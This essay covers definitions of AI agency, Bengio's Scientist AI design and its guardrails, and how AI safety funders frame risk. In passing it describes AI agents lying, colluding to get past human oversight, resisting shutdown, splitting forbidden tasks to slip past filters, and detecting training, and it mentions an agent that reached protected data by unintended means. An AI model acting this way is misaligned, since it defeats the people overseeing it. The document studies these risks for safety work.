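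Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel define agency by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) summarises their definition as the ability to perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions in several domains with limited external control. A thermostat needs little control but has one simple goal in one domain. A chess program has a harder goal but is also limited to one domain. A coding agent can work on anything from a game to a bank's payment system.

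This list is more useful than Dung's for judging how much damage a system could do, because it includes the breadth of the system's abilities and leaves out whether the system can reflect on its reasons. Dung also wants his account to help with questions about the moral status of AI, where acting for reasons may matter more. Perhaps no list is correct for every purpose, but a designer still has to decide which property to remove.

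### Three pillars and a plan to remove one

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to remove goal-directedness from AI. In *AI Scientists*, he proposes AI that develops scientific theories but has no goals and does not act in the world. Nobody would then have to work out how to give it the right goals. Recent events have added to his concern. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes incidents from 2026 in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

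The fullest early account of this plan comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three "pillars":

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent she is.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it does if its developers arbitrarily give cats twice the weight.
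- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can escape human control only if it has goals, knowledge, and the ability to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most escapes. An intelligent system with goals but no way to act couldn't carry out a plan. A self-driving car has goals and can act, but it knows too little beyond driving to plan a takeover. A system with knowledge and the ability to act but no goals would have no reason to use them against anyone.

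In practice, it is hard to remove a pillar completely. A system in a sealed computer can still influence the people who read its answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow systems might collude. They propose removing goal-directedness and also limiting affordances in case the first measure fails. The resulting system, which they call Scientist AI, would keep its intelligence but could only estimate probabilities.

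The argument covers only loss of control. A criminal could still ask such a system how to make a weapon. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also happen without any AI system having goals of its own.

Under Dung's definitions, Scientist AI would be a minimal agent. He thinks we can best predict a large language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately, and by that standard Scientist AI would have the goal of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues don't count accuracy as a goal because it doesn't favour one state of the world over another. The two views are compatible because they use different definitions. Safety depends on whether the system prefers some *effects* of its answers to others.

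### How Scientist AI would generate and check explanations

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal, describes Scientist AI as a generator of ideas held accountable by a neutral estimator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version, and calls the generator the Explainer and the estimator the Predictor.

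If a thousand websites claim that a supplement cures colds, an ordinary language model trained on them learns to complete sentences about the supplement with the same claim. For Scientist AI, developers would first convert each page of training data into a record that is true even if the claim is false, such as "this website claimed on this date that the supplement cures colds."

The Explainer then proposes statements that could account for the records. One must be the claim itself, that the supplement cures colds, and another might be that the websites copied an advertisement. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is. This should teach the system to distinguish what people say from what is true, and to explain human goals without adopting them.

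Several theories usually fit the evidence, so the system averages over them instead of choosing one. In the 2025 version of the design, the weight of each theory depends on how well it predicts the data and how simply someone could state it:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2<sup>−length in bits</sup>

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose one theory of the software implies a 1 per cent chance that the patch will corrupt files, and another implies 50 per cent. Both fit the data equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state, so it gets a quarter of the weight. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated risk is:

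0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.108

A system that relied only on the simpler theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. Averaging raises it to nearly 11 per cent, which might be enough to stop the installation.

Probability theory also provides a check on explanations. Suppose the Explainer offers a three-step proof, and the Predictor gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being right if the previous steps are. The chance that the whole proof works is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the Predictor would contradict itself if it gave the conclusion a probability of only 20 per cent. Training would penalise such contradictions, which should make persuasive explanations that don't support their conclusions less likely.

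An ordinary program called the Scaffold decides what to do with the Predictor's answers. Before it releases an answer or allows an action, it uses the Predictor as a "Guardrail" to compare the risk of harm with the risk of doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If an action would raise the risk of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, and a Guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block it.

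The same limit would allow an action that raised the risk from 40 to 50 per cent, because that raises the log-odds by only 0.41. Designers would probably want to limit the absolute increase in risk as well.

### Accurate predictions that steer events

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If developers reward a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it could learn to make forecasts that come true because people act on them.

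Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. If the bank fails, the failure can enter the data for a later training run as an ordinary event, but developers can't use it to choose between versions of the current Predictor.

Their example shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast probability between 25 and 75 per cent makes itself true. A system that favoured 5 could forecast "probably up" whenever the number was below 5 and "probably down" whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would tend to stay near 5.

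A consequence-invariant Predictor couldn't do this. Nothing in the data distinguishes up from down, so if it pushes the number up from +3, it must push it down equally hard from −3. But it could pull the number towards zero from both sides, because that treats the two directions alike. So the requirement rules out many hidden goals, but not all.

Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

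P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If we grouped randomly initialised Predictors by how well they meet the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

Nobody has measured *R* or *C*, so the case for safety rests on arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues think *R* is small because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, usually over many questions. They think *C* is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards such coordination.

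The argument for *R* would be convincing if errors were independent, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause. One wrong idea about what counts as harm could lower thousands of estimates at once. If training tended to produce that idea, *C* might also be large. The theorem allows for this possibility but doesn't establish how likely it is.

### How agency could return

Between them, the 2025 and 2026 papers identify several ways in which the system could become an agent after all:

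| How agency could return | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| A user keeps asking what an agent would do next, carries out the answers and reports the results | Another copy of the system checks the risk of each question and answer |
| A forecast influences the event it describes, such as an election | The system predicts what would happen in a world that its forecast can't affect, or withholds the forecast |
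| Training stops short of the one correct solution, leaving some freedom in the answers | More computing power, and wider margins for error |
| The system carries information from one question to the next and builds up a plan | The Predictor keeps no memory between questions |
| A hidden agent inside the network gives sensible explanations but distorts a few crucial answers | Explanations in plain language that people can audit and that must fit the probabilities |

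Some of these safeguards move a choice elsewhere. For example, several different forecasts might each come true if published, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in LawZero's design the Scaffold, not the Predictor, has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to follow written rules that outsiders can inspect. That is better than a hidden preference inside a network, but whoever writes the rules could decide which forecast comes true.

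The short-term version also lacks some of the protections of the long-term design. The long-term plan would train a system from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues plan to build an early guardrail by adapting an existing advanced model, which will already have learned to imitate people.

### Drexler's many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI without a general-purpose agent, by using a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited task. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. The collection could eventually do anything people want, without any single system that pursues long-term goals across every domain.

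In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, Drexler limits the generality and goal complexity of each service. The services may have goals, but only small ones. A flight-search service, for example, would look for a ticket to Lisbon and stop when it had returned a list. Staying switched on after that would not further its goal. Bengio and colleagues instead want one system that understands almost everything but has no goals.

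Drexler's approach fits commercial practice better, because firms already buy software for particular jobs. Its weakness is that the combined services may have abilities that the individual services lack, a problem Tomašev and colleagues also see in their "patchwork" of specialised agents. If one service assigns tasks to all the others and pursues a goal for months, the whole collection may plan as well as any single agent. So the connections between services need limits, as well as the services themselves.

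Another problem is that a customer who wants an entire trip arranged may prefer one agent to six services she has to coordinate herself. This gives companies a reason to add the coordinating agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

### Economic pressure to build agents

Scientist AI can prevent accidents only if people use it, but it faces the same pressure. An office manager wants software that sends the invoices rather than software that estimates whether sending them would be wise. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, and they expect military competition to push governments towards agents too.

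Bengio and colleagues reply that people who want agents could still use Scientist AI to check the agents' proposed actions. It could also replace agents in some scientific work, because a system that predicts the results of possible experiments can identify the most informative one. If people could get many of the benefits of AI this way, governments might find it easier to agree on limits for agents. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the technology could remove competitive pressure without such agreements.

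The price of the guardrail remains a problem. Bengio told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that his approach requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most such approaches differ significantly from the standard way of building advanced models. Bengio and colleagues also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A company selling one leading model might therefore have to pay for two.

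LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. That should help show whether the method can compete. The 2026 paper doesn't settle this, since it describes what converting training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm.

### When people act on a predictor's answers

Even a Predictor with no preferences could become part of an agent. For example, a short program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to get a traveller to Lisbon by Tuesday morning, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The Predictor supplies the intelligence, the program supplies the goal, and a payment card supplies the affordances. Treated as one system, the three are an agent.

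Bengio and colleagues accept this. They reply that the goal would be written in code that people can read, rather than hidden in a network's parameters, and that the Guardrail could check every step. This would be an improvement if the travel agent started buying the wrong tickets, because an engineer could read the code to see what the program was requesting.

A readable goal can still lead to harmful instrumental goals. Because the program queries the Predictor only for the action most likely to succeed, the accurate answer might be to deceive an airline employee. The Predictor would recommend this even though it has no preference for deception. The deception would be blocked only if the Guardrail classifies it as a harm and the program's owner has left the Guardrail switched on.

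Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover misuse, agents that people build around the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. *AI Safety* recommends that developers supplement the Predictor with partly independent controls. These would help against mistakes, but an owner who deliberately removed the Guardrail could remove them too. For that case, Bengio and colleagues rely on security measures and law.

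### Verifying that a system has little agency

It is easier to show that a system has a goal than to show that it has none. A mouse in an empty grid scores zero for pursuing cheese even if it is hungry, and a Predictor might behave impartially until it was asked a question relevant to a hidden goal.

Ordinary benchmarks don't solve this problem, because they measure how well a system performs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects tests for five properties: environmental interaction, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. One measure of tool use adds a point for the best use of a tool, subtracts a point for misuse, and subtracts half a point for ignoring a better tool. A low score could mean that the system has no goal, lacks skill, or is hiding its skill.

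*Active Inference* (2026) proposes a profile closer to the standard theory. The profile would measure whether a system's actions arise from states like beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and can be causally explained in terms of them. This would be more informative than a benchmark, but researchers would first need to identify the states that cause a system's actions. Arghal and colleagues had trouble doing that even for a model moving around a small grid.

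Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence-invariance is hard to certify from behaviour. They would rather build it into the training objective, so that inspectors could check the objective and the data instead of trying to prove that the finished system has no goals. Checking the objective and the data is much easier, but even with the right objective, training might produce a network with some aim other than accurate prediction.

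In reply, Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden aim would have to either appear in the system's explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors. They concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in words, so auditors couldn't rely on explanations alone. The argument then depends on coordinated errors being rare, which in turn depends on the two unmeasured numbers in the theorem.

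Another LawZero study is a reason for caution about testing. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models from three families while the models processed a sentence. The researchers either switched off part of the activity, which developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, which developers sometimes do when a model is in use. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart.

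The researchers suggest that such a signal might let a model detect that it is being trained. They haven't shown that models use it to behave differently, and the experiment involved ordinary language models. But an inspector may be wrong to assume that a system can't distinguish training from use.

Researchers could start with a system small enough to study exhaustively. For example, they could train thousands of small Predictors to forecast the moving number and count how many steer it towards a particular value. They could then reward some of the Predictors for steering and see whether the tests detect the difference. The results might not carry over to large networks, but they would be a first measurement of how often training produces a Predictor that steers.

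## What funding calls say about where the danger lies

The Alignment Project, a major fund led by UK AISI, which also reported the Mythos 5 incident, has helped pay for LawZero's work on Scientist AI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the part of Scientist AI that checks hypotheses as "trained to minimise agency." Other funders want research on goals that a model picks up by accident, or on what happens when thousands of agents interact.

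The main calls of 2025 and 2026 differ most on whether the danger starts inside one AI system or in the interactions between several. A call is only partial evidence of what a funder fears, because funders look for work that nobody else will pay for and that their own staff can judge.

### Open Philanthropy and goals that nobody gave

Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a call for technical safety research that closed in April 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. *A Call for AI Safety Research* describes the risk that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process."

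Two scenarios shaped the call. In the first, AI systems about as capable as people gain influence in business, government or the military. One of them might acquire goals that nobody planned and that conflict with what its developers and users want, and it would be well placed to achieve them. Open Philanthropy calls the reasons to expect such goals plausible but not conclusive. One reason is that AI systems sometimes act strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained.

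In the second scenario, AI becomes far more capable than people and today's safety techniques stop working. Most of them work only if the system can't completely outsmart us and doesn't look far enough ahead to pursue aims far removed from its training.

Both scenarios place the danger in a model's own goals. The Mythos 5 incident fits this only in part, because someone gave that model the goal of retrieving the protected data, and the trouble came from the means it chose. The call would still have covered research on such an incident, since one of its topics is how to find inputs that lead an agent to do, competently and purposefully, what its developers clearly tried to prevent.

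The call lists 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred the areas it was most eager to fund and put a dagger next to those it would hold to a high bar.

| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending AI systems in tests | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deceiving evaluators | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Looking inside models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
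| Predicting behaviour from general principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half of the starred areas are in the first group, in which one team tries to make an AI system obey a safety rule very reliably and another looks for cases where it fails. In a "control evaluation", for example, researchers test whether misaligned AI systems could work together to get past human oversight. Because they are testing what would happen if a model had misaligned goals, they don't first have to establish that any existing model has them.

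The area closest to Dennett's account is "black-box LLM psychology", where researchers would ask whether a language model has stable values, goals or preferences across many different inputs. Open Philanthropy marked this area with neither a star nor a dagger, a middle position it also took on probes that monitor a model's internal activity.

A philosopher studying what makes something an agent would probably have applied under "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". Open Philanthropy marked this topic with a dagger, along with new approaches to aligning superintelligence and new designs for more transparent language models, and advised applicants who had a choice to avoid all three. It also wrote that it is extremely hard to reason well about the risks of advanced AI, so the high bar may reflect how difficult such proposals are to judge rather than a low opinion of the subject.

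Open Philanthropy admitted that the list is "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with." It did not mean the list as a ranking by importance, and it expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas. But it warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two scenarios. A researcher who thought language models had no goals could still propose a better monitoring tool, but might have had to explain how the tool would help if a model did have goals.

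Earlier grants had a similar focus. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records that Open Philanthropy recommended about $16.6 million for alignment research in 2022, some of it for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. The news outlet Transformer, which discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, estimates in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. If that estimate is right, the 2025 call offered more than three times the 2024 total.

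Coefficient Giving's more recent calls cover other subjects. *Request for Proposals* describes one on AI governance, with a January 2026 deadline, for projects that reduce catastrophic risks. A call on using AI for forecasting closed in February, and *Request for Proposals* adds that the organisation is winding down the fund behind it. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a third call, open until August, which offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. That call focuses on AI's effects on society, regardless of whether a model has goals of its own.

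Another technical call may follow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises placements with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, and the possible tasks include writing part of "a future RFP" (request for proposals).

### The Alignment Project's two questions

The Alignment Project funds research on two questions, which AISI sets out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*:

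1. How can we prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten our collective security, even if they attempt to?
2. How can we design AI systems that don't attempt such actions in the first place?

UK AISI labels the first question "AI control" in its introduction to the agenda. For the travel-booking model, a control researcher might set the payment card to decline any purchase the traveller hasn't approved. A researcher working on the second question would try to train a model that never makes an unapproved purchase.

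Both questions depend on the word "attempt", so the fund assumes very little about agency. A model can attempt an attack whether it is imitating a story about hackers or has a goal of gaining power. Anyone who thinks a single machine can act, even in a minimal sense, could work on either question. The questions apply less well to harm that no system attempts, such as thousands of travel models pushing up fares by competing for the same seats.

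AISI organised its research agenda by academic discipline, and warns that the amount of detail about a topic doesn't show how important it is. The level of detail depends largely on what AISI's staff and their collaborators had already worked on. AISI also chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A topic's inclusion therefore shows that AISI saw a gap there, but not that it considered the topic the greatest danger.

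The fund does look beyond single models in economics, one of the disciplines on the list. Some safety plans use one AI system to monitor another, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invites research on how to stop the two from colluding. It also invites research on what developers should reward when reporting a probability changes that probability, a problem LawZero has to solve if people are to act on Scientist AI's forecasts. Most of the problems in this area involve a human dealing with a possibly misaligned AI. Collusion matters mainly because it would defeat the human's safeguards, and none of these problems requires the colluding systems to form a group agent.

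On the project's website, UK AISI quotes two of the fund's advisers, both computer scientists, who want "provable guarantees" of alignment for different reasons. Andrea Lincoln says that a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure", which a system would exert if it searched for ways around its safeguards. Shafi Goldwasser worries that AI is an attractive target for attackers. The first threat comes from the AI itself and the second from people, but one proof might help with both.

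The fund received more than 800 applications in its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and chose 60, so about one in 13 succeeded. The criteria in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* are relevance, feasibility, innovation, clear outputs, and a team that is likely to deliver. Each of the project's many backers could also score applications by its own criteria.

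Those backers include governments, charities and AI companies. The fund began with about £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wants independent researchers to test ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed, and mentions conceptual and theoretical work in particular. Open Philanthropy had set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk, but not for theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly. OpenAI adds that its money does not influence which projects the fund selects.

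The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, as a member of the fund's advisory board. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in a separate selection process. Still, Bengio's role makes the award to LawZero weaker evidence of outside interest in non-agentic AI than a grant from a fund unconnected to him would be.

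The government announced in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but UK AISI later dropped the plan, at least for this year. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

In other programmes, AISI has placed the danger elsewhere. UK AISI's *Grants* describes an earlier scheme that selected 20 projects on "systemic" safety, meaning how AI affects the social, economic and technical systems around it. One theme in UK AISI's list of those awards was how AI agents might compete or collude without their designers intending it. AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, covers criminal misuse of AI and attacks that manipulate AI systems.

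### Where ten Alignment Project awards place the risk

At least ten of the project's awards have short public descriptions. AISI describes three, and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, describes four more. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen describes one.

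The table sorts these awards by where the harm would start, according to their descriptions, and ignores where the researchers would try to stop it. "One system" means in the training, aims or behaviour of a single AI system, and "Interaction" means when several agents work together or against one another.

| Researchers | What they are studying | Where the harm starts |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | AI that judges the reliability of information, with a low-agency checker | One system |
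| Silverstein and Ganguli | A training method with more predictable results | One system |
| Kong | Whether further training can correct cheating and deception after release | One system |
| Van Roy | How training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk | One system |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Models that detect tests and behave differently in them | One system |
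| Jiang | How to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to find | One system (doubtful) |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Incentives, rules and memory for AI systems | One system (doubtful) |
| Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | What data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | One system (doubtful) |
| Jin | Guarantees from game theory for agents that work together | Interaction |
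| Kahn | How AI learns, using simulated physics data | None stated |

Eight of the ten fall under "one system", but three of these could go elsewhere. The economists Bergemann and Morris want to design the institutions and "rules of the game" around AI, so their remedy lies outside the system, though the harm they have in mind seems to start inside it. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* discusses a later paper they wrote with Andrew Koh on how to govern an agent whose true abilities and objectives nobody can fully observe.

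The rare failures in Jiang's project include jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules, so the harmful goal may belong to the user. In the Duchi project, the problem could start with the people who supply the data, if they misreport their preferences. Even if all three awards moved to other categories, five of the ten would remain under "one system".

Kahn's project is hard to place for a different reason. He wants to generate data with a known underlying structure and use it to test whether a model has learned that structure. This could help anyone who needs to predict what a model will do, but the description doesn't mention a particular harm.

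The five clear cases don't depend on a common idea of agency. LawZero treats agency as something to remove. Silverstein and Ganguli want to know which of many possible solutions training will settle on, a question that also applies to an image classifier. Kong's project comes closer to Open Philanthropy's concern, since Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where he works, describes models that drift from their original purpose without the user's knowledge.

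These ten awards are not a random sample. AISI picked its three to illustrate the fund's range, and the other seven are known because institutions announced them. The proportions among the roughly 50 remaining awards could be quite different.

### Calls about many interacting agents

In June 2026, five organisations opened a joint call for research on large populations of AI agents, the clearest alternative to the focus on single models. They were the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and ARIA (a UK government agency that funds ambitious research). The call offers up to $10 million in total, in grants of up to $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

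The funders argue that focusing only on the safety and alignment of individual models is "insufficient". They expect agents belonging to different people and companies to increasingly share digital infrastructure. A traveller's agent might deal with one that sets an airline's prices and another that sells a hotel's rooms. Each could do exactly what its owner wants, and the result could still be bad for all three owners. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) presents the call as the start of a new era, after a decade of making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

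There are four research areas:

- realistic simulated environments in which to study many agents
- the science of how networks of agents behave and fail
- stronger systems for establishing an agent's identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor and control agents after release

The funders especially emphasize simulated environments, because progress in the other areas is hard to compare without them. They want simulations in which advanced agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memories and budgets, much as Rajcic and Søgaard recommend. They also want researchers to establish when a simulation's results should be trusted outside it.

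Unlike Open Philanthropy, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners openly invite work on what counts as an agent. They are particularly interested in cases where a group forms a "collective agent", with coherent "goals" (their quotation marks), strategies or abilities that nobody could predict from its members alone. They want formal definitions of collective agency that researchers can apply to realistic cases. They say some existing definitions require far too many observations and experiments, while others rely on abstractions that are hard to apply in practice.

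Some of the dangers that funding calls list are group-level instrumental goals, such as coordinating to resist a shutdown or accumulating resources together. Agents might also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, so that no agent's safety filter detects it. Other listed dangers could arise even if nobody could sensibly attribute a goal to the network, such as an attack spreading from one agent to the next or one failure setting off many others.

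Three papers inspired the call, and each came from one of its funders. Two describe multi-agent risk, one by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the other by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The third explains the reasoning behind ARIA's programme on trust between agents. The funders had therefore adopted this threat model before they invited proposals, so the call adds no independent evidence that the threat is serious.

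The call also requires applicants to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. A company whose agents keep disrupting its own warehouse has a strong reason to pay for a solution. But if agents from a hundred companies make a market unstable, each company can wait for the others to act. The call concentrates on the second kind of problem, which may or may not be the most dangerous.

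According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the funders expected to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. The awards will be better evidence of what the funders judged worth funding than the call, which indicates what they wanted to support.

ARIA's own programme, *Scaling Trust*, is larger, with a budget of nearly £50 million to help AI agents "coordinate securely on our behalf." The problem it addresses is that agents have no reliable way to deal with strangers. When a traveller's agent pays a hotel's agent, neither can easily check whom the other represents or whether it will keep its side of the deal.

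ARIA pays for open-source tools that work out what a user needs, negotiate, reason about security and report their actions in a form that others can verify. It also funds basic research, including three new research centres, aiming to replace trial and error with theoretical guarantees. Three companies are helping it build the "Arena", where people will be able to test these tools. ARIA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027.

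The joint call, by contrast, concentrates on testing and strengthening the infrastructure agents already use to communicate, because its funders think replacing it is less practical once many companies have adopted it.

Another funder, the Foresight Institute, includes people among the interacting agents. In its call *Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios*, it warns of deception and collusion, as well as concentrated power and a fragmented society. Of these calls, this one comes closest to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that people will lose their influence over institutions.

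### Overlapping funders and missing subjects

Some funders are concerned about both single models and networks. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA support both the Alignment Project and the joint multi-agent call. Schmidt Sciences ran a separate call in 2026 on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced AI systems. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two tiers of grants, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to more than $5 million.

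Some funding addresses dangers in which the agent is a human. The AI Safety Fund has awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Another, the California Institute of Technology, is using AI to detect biological threats that involve proteins. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon would be dangerous however an AI agent is defined.

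The enactive account is harder to find. None of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas or the ten Alignment Project awards concerns whether a system produces and maintains itself. Enactive researchers could have applied to either programme. The Alignment Project welcomed cognitive scientists, and Open Philanthropy might have considered Cannon's proposal for an AI with a body and a precarious existence under its area for new approaches to aligning superintelligence. But that area had a high bar, and applicants had to explain how their plan would avoid or reduce scheming. Cannon's plan would have been hard to defend on this point, because a machine that had to keep itself alive would have more reason to scheme.

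Enactive work is absent from these calls, but it may still receive money from elsewhere. Funders of philosophy, biology or robotics could support research on self-maintenance without mentioning alignment.

### How much money is involved

| Programme | Sum | What the sum represents |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's alignment grants, 2022 | $16.6 million | Recommended grants |
| Open Philanthropy's technical safety call, 2025 | About $40 million | Planned spending over five months |
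| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | Awards to about 60 projects |
| Joint multi-agent call, 2026 | Up to $10 million | A maximum |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | The budget of a whole programme |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million | Awards to 11 recipients |
| Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing call, 2026 | $10–30 million | Planned spending |

These sums aren't strictly comparable. Some are awards and others are plans, and a funder may spend less than it planned if it receives few good proposals. But Open Philanthropy was prepared to spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough strong applications. Grants also run for different lengths of time, and the Alignment Project can provide computing credits and expert help as well as cash.

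Even the announced total for one set of grants can be hard to interpret. CIFAR announced that it was committing $1 million to its four projects. Brooks reports that each project receives $165,000 for one year and may get a second year, which comes to $660,000 if none continues and $1.32 million if all do.

The totals for Scaling Trust and the joint call could overlap, because ARIA runs Scaling Trust and might fund part of its contribution to the call from the same budget.

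Adding up the sums by where each funder places the danger would be especially misleading. OpenAI valued its contribution to the Alignment Project at $7.5 million, or £5.6 million. At that exchange rate, the project's £27 million is worth about $36 million. Adding Open Philanthropy's 2025 call brings the total to about $76 million, mostly for research on single systems. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme and the joint call come to about $77 million. The two totals are close, but nearly nine-tenths of the second is for Scaling Trust, which funds tools that help agents do business as well as research into what could go wrong when they do.

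## Does the definition drive the money?

A funder that believes groups of AI systems can be agents, and pays for research on groups, may be following its definition. But its grants would also match its definition if its staff had trained in game theory and chosen both for that reason. To separate these explanations, we need cases where they predict different grants.

If a funder cited a definition published before its call for proposals opened, that would be some evidence that definitions influence funding. Stronger evidence would be a funder that changed course after a conceptual argument while its staff, its budget and the available technology stayed the same. The most convincing evidence would be pairs of applicants with similar methods and records who received different sums because they disagreed about what an agent is. Such pairs are hard to find, since people who disagree about agency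 usually work in different ways too.

### Ideas that came before the call

Among recent funding calls, the joint call on multi-agent safety has the clearest intellectual origins. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the funders say three papers inspired them and trace those papers to earlier work, including Drexler's 2019 proposal for AI services and a 1986 work by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

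Although the three papers came from the funders, the call can still be evidence that ideas guided the funding, because an organisation that publishes an argument and then funds the research it recommends is probably acting on that argument. But the argument is mostly about how harm spreads between agents, and ARIA's interest in contracts between strangers doesn't depend on whether a group can be an agent, so someone who thought that only individuals act could have written most of the call.

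The funders do need a definition of collective agency, and they are offering to pay for a better one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* includes a proposal by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond among the existing ones it describes as hard to use. Hammond also led the earlier report on multi-agent risk, which described the danger before he and his co-authors published their definition. In this case, concern about the danger may have led to the definition.

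### Other explanations for what funders choose

Funders prefer subjects their staff can judge, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged about its 2025 call for proposals. They also need to know whether a grant has worked. That is easier to show for a team making a model harder to jailbreak, which can count successful attacks before and after, than for a philosopher clarifying the word "goal", who has nothing similar to count. Open Philanthropy also offered money for interpretability benchmarks so that researchers could compare their techniques on standard tasks.

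Funding also depends on having people and organisations to fund. Coefficient Giving recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early AI grants. The shortage continues. EA Funds, which is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, expects a great deal of new money and is betting that the field has too few organisations to use it.

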